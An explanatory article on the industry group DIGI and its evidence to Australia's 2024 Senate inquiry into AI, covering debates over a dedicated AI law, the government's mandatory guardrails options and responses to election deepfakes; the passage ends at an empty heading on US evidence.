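# Sunita Bose, DIGI and the 2024 Australian Senate inquiry into adopting artificial intelligence

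## The inquiry, DIGI and the evidence it gave

In 2024 the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence held an inquiry into what the uptake of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the country. It took evidence from government departments, universities, unions, artists' groups, AI safety campaigners and technology companies. It received 245 written submissions, including one from Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), a non-profit association that represents large online companies in Australia. Sunita Bose was DIGI's managing director at the time. Between them, DIGI, other industry associations and individual companies made arguments about whether AI needs its own binding laws, what to do about AI-made deception in elections, and whether developers may train AI systems on copyrighted work without the owners' permission.

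### The committee and its timetable

The Senate appoints a select committee to study a single subject, and the committee ends when it delivers its final report, whereas standing committees continue from one inquiry to the next. Neither kind can change the law. The members gather evidence, publish their conclusions and recommend what the government should do, but the government can reject their recommendations.

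The Senate established this committee on 26 March 2024, according to the Australian Government (2026) in its formal response to the inquiry. The terms of reference, the written instructions that fix what a committee is to examine, appear in the final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The Senate wanted an account of AI's "opportunities and impacts for Australia", including:

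- recent trends and opportunities, in particular in generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request);
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error;
- the approaches emerging in other countries to reducing those risks;
- uses of AI that could benefit citizens, the environment or the economy, for example in health and climate management;
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia;
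- potential threats from generative AI to democracy and to trust in institutions;
- the environmental impacts of AI and ways to limit them.

Copyright is not on the list, but the general wording left room for it, and authors, musicians, voice actors, publishers and broadcasters made submissions. The committee gave about fourteen pages of its final report to evidence on the creative industries and about nine to health care, the only other sector with its own section.

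Six senators sat on the committee as full members at any one time. The Australian Senate's *Members* page lists their parties and dates of service.

| Senator | Party | State or territory | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Sheldon | Labor | New South Wales | Chair |
| David Shoebridge | Greens | New South Wales | Deputy chair |
| Fatima Payman | Labor | Western Australia | Member, 26 March to 4 July 2024 |
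| Lisa Darmanin | Labor | Victoria | Member from 4 July 2024 |
| James McGrath | Liberal National | Queensland | Member |
| Linda Reynolds | Liberal | Western Australia | Member |
| David Pocock | Independent | Australian Capital Territory | Member |
| Varun Ghosh | Labor | Western Australia | Participating member |

(The PDF of the final report mistakenly lists Reynolds as a Labor senator.) A participating member may question witnesses but has no vote. Labor, the party in government, therefore held the chair but only two of the six votes. The opposition also had two, and the Greens and Pocock had one each, so Labor senators could not have carried the committee's recommendations alone. The Greens and Pocock also attached their own comments to the final report.

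The committee held six public hearings in 2024, on 20 and 21 May, 16 and 17 July, 16 August and, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*, 11 September. It also extended the inquiry. Its interim report, on AI and democracy, came out in October 2024, though the final report misprints the year as 2023, before the committee existed. The final report followed in November 2024. It has chapters on regulation, the Australian AI industry, the effects on business and workers, automated decision-making and the environment, but none on elections, because the interim report had covered them. The first of its 13 recommendations is a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI. The government tabled its response on 1 April 2026.

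### DIGI and its managing director

DIGI's description of itself has changed little over the years. In *Leaders of tech Q&A*, a 2022 interview with auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet addresses, Bose described a non-profit association that advocates for "a thriving Australian digitally-enabled economy" that protects online safety and privacy. DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) adds that the association is a "government partner" that develops industry codes, which are rules that companies in a sector write for themselves. The best known is a voluntary code on misinformation. Journalists tend to be blunter. Curtis, in *DIGI boss Sunita Bose exits role after seven years*, called it a lobby group and "the social media companies' industry group". Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because DIGI writes and administers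 codes that its members follow and also lobbies ministers, regulators and parliament on their behalf.

DIGI's exact membership in 2024 is uncertain because the available lists date from 2022 and 2026. In 2022 Bose named nine founding members (Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Snap, TikTok, Twitter and Yahoo) and four associate members (Change.org, GoFundMe, ProductReview.com.au and Redbubble). In a 2026 submission to Australia's privacy regulator, DIGI named thirteen founding members: the earlier nine without Linktree and Twitter, plus Discord, HelloFresh, Microsoft, Pinterest, Spotify and Twitch. "Founding" is evidently a class of membership, since six of the thirteen were not founding members in 2022. Apple, eBay, Google, Meta, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo are on both lists and very probably belonged throughout. It is uncertain whether Microsoft and X, formerly Twitter, were members in 2024.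 *Social media sites call for Australia to delay its ban on children younger than 16*, published by the American broadcaster ABC News in November 2024, named X among the businesses DIGI spoke for, but a news report is weaker evidence than a membership list. Amazon is on neither list, although its subsidiary Twitch is on the later one.

Neither the 2022 interview nor the 2026 submission describes how DIGI pays for its work. The term "non-profit" refers to limits on what an organisation may do with a surplus, not to who covers its costs.

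Bose ran the association and spoke for it publicly. She told auDA that her work as managing director included overseeing industry codes and making proposals in policy submissions. DIGI also sat on an advisory committee through which it worked with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Bose had come from the petition website Change.org, where she developed policies on hate speech, bullying, misinformation and data protection. She had also implemented foreign laws that, by her account, were written with only the largest companies in mind, and had found that this work could consume a smaller organisation's resources.

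That experience fits a pattern in DIGI's policy work. In 2022 Bose accepted that "laws do need to be modernised", but wanted the government to do this by thoroughly reviewing existing statutes such as the Privacy Act, with industry helping to design the changes and some method for spotting unintended consequences. Four years later DIGI took the same line on a draft privacy code for children. It strongly supported having a code but objected that the draft was too prescriptive. It asked the regulator for broader principles, rules in proportion to risk, closer alignment with the Privacy Act and a British code, and 12 to 24 months to comply. It calculated that a parent of two children who each use five kinds of online service would face at least 20 consent obligations, because each sign-up would need both the parent's consent and the child's assent. Neither document concerns an AI law, and they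 are no substitute for what DIGI told the Senate committee. They do show that DIGI commonly supports the aim of a regulation while resisting its detail, so its statements of support are hard to interpret without knowing the conditions attached.

Bose was still managing director in June 2025. In mid-2026 Curtis reported that she would leave in August, after seven years in which DIGI had grown from having Bose as its only staff member. Curtis noted that she was leaving before the government had introduced its planned "digital duty of care", a legal obligation on online companies to build safety into the design of their products.

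### Submission 155

Anyone may send a Senate committee a written submission and choose what it covers. Witnesses give oral evidence, usually at the committee's invitation, by answering senators' questions at a hearing that official reporters transcribe. Senators can test oral evidence more closely because they can ask again when a reply is vague. Witnesses who cannot answer on the spot, or whom a senator asks for figures or documents, may take the question "on notice" and reply in writing later. Senators can also send further questions in writing.

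DIGI's only evidence to the inquiry was a written submission, number 155. The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*, an appendix to the final report, lists it with no attachment or supplementary submission. The same appendix lists 59 sets of answers to questions on notice, none of them from DIGI. The second appendix, which lists hearings and witnesses, includes neither DIGI nor Bose. Committees hear only a fraction of the people and organisations that write to them, so this absence does not suggest that DIGI refused to appear.

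Bose did give oral evidence to a different Senate committee on 25 November 2024. The Australian Senate's *Introduction* (2024) identifies that inquiry as one into the bill for a minimum age on social media.

The large companies took a fuller part in the AI inquiry. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each made a submission and sent witnesses to the hearing of 16 August 2024. Of the 59 sets of answers on notice, 15 came from these four companies: six from Google, five from Amazon, three from Meta and one from Microsoft. Eight of the 15 covered questions from the August hearing, and seven covered written questions from senators. Google, for example, replied on 6 September to questions Shoebridge, Pocock and Ghosh had asked in person, and on 20 September to further questions from Sheldon. Meta's last answers arrived on 24 October, weeks before the final report. Some of the questions to Amazon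 concerned its use of Australian creative work as training data.

Other associations also wrote to the inquiry, including the Tech Council of Australia, the Australian Information Industry Association and BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents software companies. The Tech Council also faced questions at the hearing on 21 May and sent written answers to Shoebridge four weeks later. DIGI was therefore one of several groups representing the technology industry at this inquiry, and the Tech Council and Google gave the senators evidence separate from DIGI's.

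The difference in form affects how much weight the evidence can bear. When a company's representative described its practices in August, senators could ask for details and put the answers on the public record. They did not question DIGI's claims about its members' practices in this way. An association may also be unable to provide such details. At the hearing on the social media bill, a senator asked why Instagram and Snapchat did not use TikTok's methods for finding and removing under-age accounts. *Dissenting Report from Senator the Hon Matt Canavan* quotes Bose's reply that DIGI was an industry association and "cannot speak about specific companies". That is a reasonable position for an association with competing members, but it left the question unanswered. Several of the disputes over AI also depend on what a particular company has done with particular data.

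Some views are also counted twice in the record, because Google and Meta, which were almost certainly DIGI members in 2024, made their own submissions (145 and 220). When DIGI and one of these companies agree, their agreement adds little independent support for the view. A position in DIGI's Submission 155 also does not show what any one member thinks. Google and Meta develop large AI models while eBay runs a marketplace, and a text that all of them can accept may be quite different from what each would write alone.

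This account of Submission 155 is based only on the committee's reports, in which the senators cited evidence where it was relevant to their own chapters. DIGI may have addressed subjects on which the senators did not cite it, and its submission may have had a different emphasis from the reports. The arguments are those of DIGI as an organisation. Bose led it when it made the submission, but she did not necessarily write any particular sentence.

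## Whether AI needs a law of its own

DIGI told the committee that existing law already covers many uses of AI, and that the government should consider clarifying and strengthening that law before Parliament passed any law specific to AI. It also wanted governments to consider voluntary commitments, which companies publish but have no legal duty to keep. In November 2024 the committee instead recommended a dedicated AI law. The government has since decided to rely mainly on existing law.

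### Flexible rules and voluntary promises

The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on Democracy*, the main chapter of the interim report, records DIGI's argument that rules for AI need to be flexible, presumably because the technology changes so fast. DIGI concluded that governments should consider voluntary commitments by the industry, particularly international ones, because companies in many countries can adopt them quickly and together. It added that this approach would help to ensure that Australia "does not lag behind or diverge from" its major trade partners.

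Flexible rules can still be mandatory, however. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) told the same inquiry, in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that it supported AI regulation if the framework was responsive and remained fit for purpose as the technology advanced. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails, which are legal duties for the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The AIIA welcomed the proposal in *AIIA Welcomes Australian Government's AI Mandatory Guardrails Proposal and Voluntary Standard* (2024) and urged the government to introduce the guardrails before the next election. A month later, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), it again asked for clear, risk-based rules and a framework flexible enough for innovation. The AIIA's support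 is not very surprising, because it had taken part in the expert group that advised on the guardrails. Still, it accepted binding duties even though it started from nearly the same premise as DIGI.

Australia also had a recent, though narrow, example of a binding rule adapted to new technology. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies write codes, which the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, can make enforceable by registering them. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the commissioner asked for changes to the code for search engines to reflect recent advances in generative AI. The commissioner registered the code in September 2023, and it took effect in March 2024. Its duties on generative AI cover only the most harmful material, such as child sexual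 exploitation.

DIGI's argument about speed was stronger. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, and the Australian Senate noted that the House of Commons was still reviewing it in September 2024. DIGI pointed to an accord on the 2024 elections and to a White House summit in 2023, where major technology companies made commitments on safety, security and trust. One was to help consumers recognise when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content.

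The later history of the White House commitments is less encouraging. They were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to a passage quoted by NetChoice (2025), an American association of online businesses, in a filing to the White House that October. NetChoice wanted neither the commitments nor binding rules. It objected to vague and subjective terms, and argued that companies had not really volunteered, given the federal government's "enormous leverage" over them. In a summary of its filing, NetChoice asked the government to revoke the commitments formally. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) noted that many technology companies had once signed them enthusiastically. If an industry's support for its own promises can fade after a change of government, the promises are a weak basis for coordination between countries.

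Australia already had voluntary rules in the eight AI Ethics Principles, which the government published in 2019. In 2023 it asked whether the country needed more and received 510 submissions. The department reported an "overwhelming view" that voluntary compliance with the principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. That view is compatible with DIGI's point about speed, because voluntary rules can come before binding ones. The government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside its guardrails proposal so that businesses could start developing the practices a later law would require.

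The concern about trade partners had support beyond the technology industry. The consultancy Deloitte told the committee that compatible rules would make it easier to deploy AI across borders. The Australian Institute of Company Directors cited advice from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, against rules stricter than those overseas or inconsistent with them. The committee shared the concern but saw it as a reason for a dedicated AI law. By late 2024 the European Union had an AI Act in force, Canada had a bill, and the British government had announced one. The committee also counted the United States, "including Colorado", among the places an Australian law would match.

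The argument therefore depends on which partners are meant, and partners change their policies. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. Whether or not Australia adopts a law on the European model, its policy would now differ from that of either the EU or the US federal government.

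### How far existing law reaches

DIGI's other argument was that "many uses of AI systems in Australia are already subject to regulatory frameworks". The committee quoted this statement in Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the final report. It cited DIGI only for this point in its discussion of risk-based regulation, which imposes heavier duties on riskier uses and leaves uses such as weather monitoring largely alone.

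Several organisations with little in common with DIGI took a similar position. The public broadcaster SBS thought a separate AI law might duplicate existing rules. The Governance Institute of Australia wanted the government to review how well company, privacy and consumer law already worked for AI. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, said that discrimination law already applies to new technology. She said the government should adapt existing laws first and then regulate the new problems that remained, which was much the same order that DIGI recommended.

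The department had meanwhile identified gaps in existing laws. Legislators wrote many of them on the assumption that a human makes each decision, so it is often unclear whether the developer of an AI system or the organisation using it is legally responsible for the result. People may also be unable to seek redress because they cannot find out how a system reached its output. The main difficulty for DIGI's case is the government's conclusion in January 2024 that existing laws do not adequately prevent harms from AI before they occur. A discrimination claim can compensate someone afterwards, but it does not require anyone to test the software beforehand. Parliament could add such a requirement to existing laws, but the passages the committee cited do not show whether DIGI would have accepted that.

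### Three ways to impose the guardrails

The September 2024 proposals paper contained ten guardrails and three options for making them law. Software that ranks job applicants shows how the options differ. The department listed it among its examples of harm that had already happened, citing a hiring program that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men over women.

An organisation would first ask whether a use of AI was high-risk. The department proposed that the organisation consider the risks to people's rights, health and safety, the risk of legal or similarly significant effects, and the risks to groups and to society as a whole, along with how severe and widespread any harm would be. Software that ranks CVs would very probably count as high-risk, because it can discriminate on grounds such as sex or race and it affects whether people get work. The EU's AI Act also treats such software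 as high-risk.

The guardrails would then apply to both the developer and the employer. They would require:

- tests before release, for instance of whether the software treats men and women differently, and monitoring afterwards;
- information from the developer to the employer about the training data, the limits of the software and its risks;
- oversight by someone qualified to interpret the rankings, who could intervene or reverse a decision;
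- notice to applicants that AI is informing the decision, and a way for them to challenge it;
- records, and an assessment before release to certify that the software complies.

The assessor could be the developer, an outside firm or a public body. These duties would be broadly the same under all three legislative options, which differ in where Parliament would put the duties and who would enforce them.

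| Option | Where the duties would sit | Who would enforce them | Effect on the ranking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amend existing laws | In separate statutes, sector by sector | The regulator for each sector | Parliament might add the duties to workplace, privacy and discrimination law one at a time. A developer that also sold software for ranking loan applicants could face different wording in financial law. |
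| 2. Framework law | Definitions and guardrails in one new law, with amendments to existing ones | Existing regulators | The same definition of high-risk would cover jobs and loans, but different regulators would apply it. |
| 3. One AI Act | Definitions, guardrails and enforcement powers in one new law | Bodies and powers that the Act provides for | The developer and the employer would answer to a single AI regime for both products. |

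Existing laws would continue to apply under every option. A rejected applicant who alleged sex discrimination would still rely on discrimination law, although test results and records kept under the guardrails might make the case easier to prove. The risk of duplicating existing laws is therefore greatest under Option 3, while Option 1 is the most likely to leave a use of AI outside any sector's rules.

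### The committee's three recommendations

The committee chose Option 3, recommending new, dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy (Recommendation 1). It rejected Option 1 because it expected separate amendments to produce inconsistent rules and let some protections "fall through the cracks". It also saw the speed of change as a reason not to rely on existing law, because if the technology kept changing, Parliament would have to keep updating many statutes instead of one. The committee conceded that an AI Act could duplicate existing rules, but judged that wider coverage, better coordination and consistency with other countries outweighed this drawback.

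These are good reasons to reject Option 1, but much weaker reasons to prefer Option 3 to Option 2. A framework law would also provide one set of definitions and guardrails for the whole economy, and the department classed both options as whole-of-economy approaches. They differ mainly in enforcement, and the committee did not explain why a new enforcement regime would work better than existing regulators with new powers. It said it saw merit in both options. It also described the case for adapting existing laws as coming "particularly" from big technology companies, which understates the evidence it had heard from Finlay, SBS and others.

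The committee's Recommendation 2 was to define high-risk AI through general principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples. A business whose product was on the list would know that the law applied to it, which principles alone might leave unclear. The principles could still cover uses missing from the list, including dangerous ones that nobody foresaw. The Tech Council of Australia and the Law Council of Australia both supported this combination when the government consulted on the guardrails. The committee did not record which of the three options the Tech Council preferred, so the Tech Council's support for the definition is not evidence that it wanted an AI Act.

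Under Recommendation 3 the list would expressly include general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers cannot foresee every use of these models, and the department had warned that a particular risk might become foreseeable only when it was too late to prevent the harm. The committee's own reasons focused more on the companies' market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material and their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. It could also point to outside evidence of secrecy. In May 2024 Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave OpenAI's GPT-4 49 points out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

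Some developers objected that compliance would be burdensome. The committee replied that companies rich enough to build such models could afford to comply. That is persuasive for Google, Amazon and Meta, but the recommendation covers general-purpose models of any size, and a small developer may not have those resources. The department had asked whether the guardrails should apply to all such models or only the more capable ones, and suggested a possible threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations, but the committee did not take up the idea. Market power and evasive answers may justify competition or transparency rules, but they do not measure how dangerous a model is.

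### The other senators' views

In their *Dissenting report*, the two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, argued that an AI Act should be a last resort, used only to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close. They cited DIGI, the Financial Services Council and the Governance Institute, and repeated the final report's summary of DIGI's position almost word for word. They also said an AI Act would "invariably" reduce private sector productivity when productivity growth was already close to zero, but gave no estimate of the effect.

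On Recommendations 2 and 3, McGrath and Reynolds argued that a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were robust enough to cover them all. This overlooks the committee's reason for the list, which was to give businesses more certainty. The senators also described the risks of large language models to privacy and cybersecurity as unprecedented, complained that Australia barely regulated such models and called the government's inaction "a disgrace". Yet they wanted the government to exhaust a slower, piecemeal route before it considered a dedicated law.

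The Australian Greens and David Pocock wanted the government to do more than the committee had proposed. Shoebridge, writing for the Greens, objected that the focus on high-risk AI neglected mainstream uses, many of them beneficial but all carrying some risk. He asked for a national AI strategy that would cover investment, the workforce and the environment. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all of the committee's recommendations and wanted the guardrails legislation in the next sitting period. He also asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget.

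### The government's answer

The government did not introduce the guardrails on Pocock's timetable. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the government to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort and to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. This was close to what DIGI and the Coalition senators had argued. In the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), Shoebridge accused the commission of using overly optimistic financial projections to avoid proper AI rules.

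The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025. Its three goals were to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For safety, the government chose to build on existing legal frameworks, and it repeated that choice in its formal response to the committee, dated March 2026. There it answered Recommendations 1 to 3 together with several others, without stating whether it accepted or rejected any of them. The government wrote that established laws, including privacy, consumer, workplace, online safety and discrimination law, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It did not mention the mandatory guardrails in the response.

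The response in effect rejects all three recommendations. It also falls short of Option 1, because it does not commit the government to writing the guardrails into existing statutes. In September 2024 the same Labor government had called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. By 2026 it was describing existing frameworks as robust, though it still accepted that regulation must keep pace with the technology. The outcome is close to what DIGI asked for, but the Productivity Commission and others had given similar advice, so DIGI may not have brought it about.

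The proposals in the additional comments fared somewhat better. The National AI Plan covers much of what the Greens wanted in a national strategy, although Shoebridge was not satisfied with it. The Australian AI Safety Institute is a counterpart to the safety centre Pocock proposed. The government is funding it with A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute's work includes testing the most advanced models and advising ministers and regulators on whether the law is keeping up. It is not a regulator, so its findings will bind companies only if someone else acts on them.

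Australia still had no single AI law in September 2026. That month, Shoebridge complained in an Australian Greens (2026) statement that responsibility for AI was spread across government and a "mosh mash of legislation". One of the existing laws, the Privacy Act, will change on 10 December 2026. According to the Australian Government's (2026) response, the organisations it covers will then have to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information they use to make them.

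This is a modest gain for someone whose application the ranking software has rejected. If the employer falls under the Act and the decision counts as substantially automated, the applicant will be able to learn from the privacy policy that the employer makes such decisions. The guardrails would have required the employer to tell applicants directly and give them a way to challenge the result. They would also have required the software to be tested before anyone used it.

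## Election deepfakes and voluntary commitments

One of the two voluntary schemes that DIGI cited to the committee was the "Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections", which twenty-five technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed in February 2024. It mainly addressed deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they did not. The committee doubted that such pledges would be enough, but it still recommended voluntary codes for the next federal election because it thought there was too little time to design a good law.

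### What the companies promised

DIGI described the accord as a set of commitments to deploy technology against harmful AI-generated content "meant to deceive voters". Microsoft gave a fuller account in its submission, quoted in the interim report. The signatories would combat material that faked the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important people, or that gave false information about voting. They wanted to make deepfakes harder to create and authentic content easier to identify.

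The interim report records what some of the signatories told the senators about their own products, but does not assess how well they kept these promises. Google said that election advertisers had to prominently disclose any AI-generated or digitally altered material. Its chatbot, Gemini, declined to answer questions on some election topics and sent users to Google's search engine instead. Meta said it might visibly label content with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Amazon put hidden markers in pictures from its Titan image generator but called its work on the technology "incomplete", and Microsoft was still "actively exploring" such markers.

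These statements show that the companies had rules and tools in place or in development, but not how many deepfakes they caught or missed. Google told the senators that it removed deepfakes "robustly and rapidly", but the interim report gives no figure for removals. By contrast, authorities in South Korea, which banned election deepfakes by law, identified 388 violations before the general election of April 2024.

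The accord's title also limited it to elections in 2024, and Australia did not hold its next federal election until May 2025.

### A deepfake that follows the rules

Suppose that, under 2024 law, a party released a campaign video falsely showing a rival candidate promising to close the local hospital. The party paid to promote the video and added a line naming the official who authorised it and giving the party's contact details.

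That line would satisfy section 321D of the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, explains in its *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026) that the section exists so that voters know who is addressing them and can hold that person or party accountable. The section covers paid advertisements, printed items such as leaflets and how-to-vote cards, and anything from a candidate or party, if the main purpose is to influence how people vote. It does not require the content to be true. If the party had left the line off, the AEC could have acted, but only over the missing line. A private citizen who posted the same video without paying to promote it might not need an authorisation.

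According to the AEC's *AI & elections*, a recorded campaign call must open with an authorisation whether the voice is human or AI-generated.

Section 329 makes it an offence to communicate material during an election period that is likely to mislead voters about casting a vote, and courts have read it very narrowly. It does not cover a lie about a hospital, which may change whom people vote for but does not mislead them about how to vote. The section would have applied if the fake candidate had given false instructions for filling in the ballot paper. In the Australian Greens' comments on the interim report, Shoebridge likewise concluded that a deepfake of the prime minister was legal as long as someone had properly authorised it.

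The candidate would have had to rely on private legal action, for example under intellectual property or tort law. The legal scholar Andrew Ray, whose work the committee cited, thought this inadequate because anyone can upload a deleted video again. He wanted courts to be able to ban republication and compel the publisher to correct the record. Many Australians also vote before election day, so some would have voted before the candidate could respond. Sexual deepfakes were an exception. In August 2024 Parliament strengthened the offences for sharing sexually explicit material without consent, and these cover AI-made material whoever authorises it.

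The accord concerned what a video faked, regardless of who had authorised it, so it did not have the same gap. A signatory could have refused to generate the hospital video, or labelled or removed it. But the party could have used software from a company that had not signed, and each signatory decided for itself what was deceptive.

Watermarking was supposed to help with detection. Usually, an AI developer's software marks each image or video with a signal that other software can read but people can't see. If the party's advertising agency made the hospital video with such a tool, a social media platform could detect the signal in the upload and add a visible label.

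This can fail in several ways:

- the agency might use a tool that adds no watermark, or remove the one it finds;
- the platform might not look for watermarks. Google told the committee that it identified AI-generated content in its products from context or from information supplied by the creator;
- without a visible label, an ordinary viewer would learn nothing from the hidden signal;
- someone might forge a watermark, a risk raised by the Tech Council of Australia, which supported the technology but said it was no "silver bullet".

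Adding a false watermark to a genuine recording could be particularly harmful. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation warned of a "liars dividend", in which wrongdoers can dismiss true accusations as fake once the public distrusts everything.

Adobe told the committee about a complementary method called Content Credentials, which labels content with names, dates and the tools used, so that viewers can check where it came from. This is more useful for proving that footage is real. The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology suggested that platforms gradually exclude or demote political content that fails such checks. That might limit the spread of the hospital video, but presumably also of a bystander's genuine phone footage of a candidate.

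Even with a perfect watermark, viewers would learn only that the video was made with AI, not that the candidate never made the promise. Parties also use AI for satire and ordinary illustration.

Parties have already made advertisements of roughly this kind. In The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, recalled that the Canberra Liberals released a fully AI-generated advertisement for the Australian Capital Territory's 2024 election. It included a deepfake of the Labor chief minister.

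### DIGI's code and its critics

Reset.Tech, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of digital platforms, gave the committee the most direct argument against relying on voluntary measures. It said that platforms decide "on a minute-to-minute basis" how to manage the risks of generative AI, but that nobody can compel them to show Australian regulators how they make these decisions or to change their policies. This argument applies well to the accord, because outsiders had to rely on what the signatories chose to tell them.

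The Centre for the Public Square, part of the think tank Per Capita, told the committee that the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation, a scheme closer to DIGI, had proved ineffectual. The interim report repeats this criticism without the reasons for it, so the criticism carries less weight than Reset.Tech's argument.

DIGI administers the code, which dates from 2021. DIGI (2025) listed eight signatories: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch. X is not among them. Six of the eight also appear on DIGI's 2026 list of founding members, so DIGI largely administers the code for companies whose interests it represents. The signatories release data on their work under the code, which partly answers Reset.Tech, but no law obliges them to.

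The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, oversees the code. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), a group of four regulators, described this oversight to the committee in *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Because the code is voluntary, ACMA can't use it to force a company to act.

DIGI does not appear to have answered Per Capita directly. The closest reply is Sunita Bose's general defence of the code in September 2025, in Cyber Daily's *Industry body opens consultation on review of Australian Code of Practice* (2025). Bose said that the code had become "foundational to our policy response" to these issues in Australia. Australia may well rely on the code that much, but her statement does not address how well it works.

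The government had tried to reduce this reliance. On 12 September 2024 it introduced a misinformation and disinformation bill that would have placed new duties on platforms and given ACMA new powers. The bill covered political material, including material made with AI. Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds called it "dystopian" and argued that no government body could decide what counts as misinformation. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024 because it lacked the votes in the Senate, and the voluntary code remained in place.

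DIGI opened a review of the code on 30 September 2025 and took submissions until 3 November. Its discussion paper covered the code's scope, governance and oversight. One response, the *Submission to the 2025 Review of the Australian Code of Practice*, argued that the code conflates two kinds of harm that need different policies: harm to individuals who see dangerous content, such as false medical advice, and harm to everyone when the general quality of information declines. Election deepfakes seem to belong mainly to the second kind, since the hospital video might distort the result without injuring any of its viewers. It is unclear what changes, if any, came out of the review.

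### Why the committee still chose voluntary codes

The committee thought it nearly certain that people would use AI to spread disinformation at the next federal election. It considered two remedies stronger than voluntary codes but did not recommend using either immediately.

The first was to let the AEC police AI-generated political content. Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if it had to rule on the truth of political claims. He was willing to deal with falsehoods about voting itself, such as where and when to vote, but said the AEC lacked the legal and technical means to do even that properly. The committee agreed that the AEC's role should not expand that far.

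The other was a temporary ban like South Korea's, which covered deepfakes used for campaigning in the 90 days before the election. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the senators that South Korea had combined the law with money for the regulator to enforce it and close enough contact with social media companies to get material taken down fast. The committee was interested but saw problems. It did not know how a ban would protect parody and satire, or who would enforce it if the AEC did not want to. A ban might also breach the implied freedom of political communication, a constitutional limit on laws that burden political speech. The committee concluded that there was probably not enough time to consult on a proper scheme and pass it before the election.

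That left voluntary measures. The committee accepted that watermarking, industry codes and the companies' work with electoral bodies were "providing some mitigation", but was not convinced that they would ever be comprehensive or robust enough. Its five recommendations therefore combined voluntary codes in the short term with a review that could lead to binding rules.

| Recommendation | Response of the Coalition senators |
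|---|---|
| 1. Implement voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling before the next federal election | No objection in principle, but they would wait to see how US policies performed at the US election |
| 2. Review the options for regulating political deepfakes, including mandatory codes and bans during election periods, so that Parliament can act before the following election | They welcomed a review but would oppose rushed laws, especially any that restricted speech |
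| 3. Design any such laws to fit with the mandatory guardrails, the misinformation bill and planned laws on truth in political advertising | Strong opposition |
| 4. Apply the mandatory guardrails to AI systems used in electoral or political settings | No objection in principle, with the same wait for US evidence |
| 5. Improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians and government agencies | No objection, but they wanted extensive consultation with the Opposition |

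Recommendation 1 came close to what DIGI wanted, and DIGI had also cited speed as one of its reasons. The recommendation's weakness is that people who intend to deceive voters have no reason to label their work. Codes could still have been useful if they led the main AI developers to watermark by default and the main platforms to check for watermarks.

The Greens and Pocock wanted a ban in time for the election. The Greens' version would have run from the issue of the election writs, which formally start the campaign, until the day after the vote. It exempted parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, which answered one of the committee's questions. Shoebridge described the ban as covering "unauthorised" AI-generated videos of candidates, by which he presumably meant videos made without the candidate's permission, because a ban on videos without an electoral authorisation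 would have missed the case he complained about.

Pocock went further and proposed banning all generative AI content in election material, followed by mandatory codes. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold another without it. His ban would have been simpler to state but much harder to police, because a leaflet drafted with a chatbot looks like any other. Neither he nor the Greens named a body to enforce the ban.

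### The evidence from the United States

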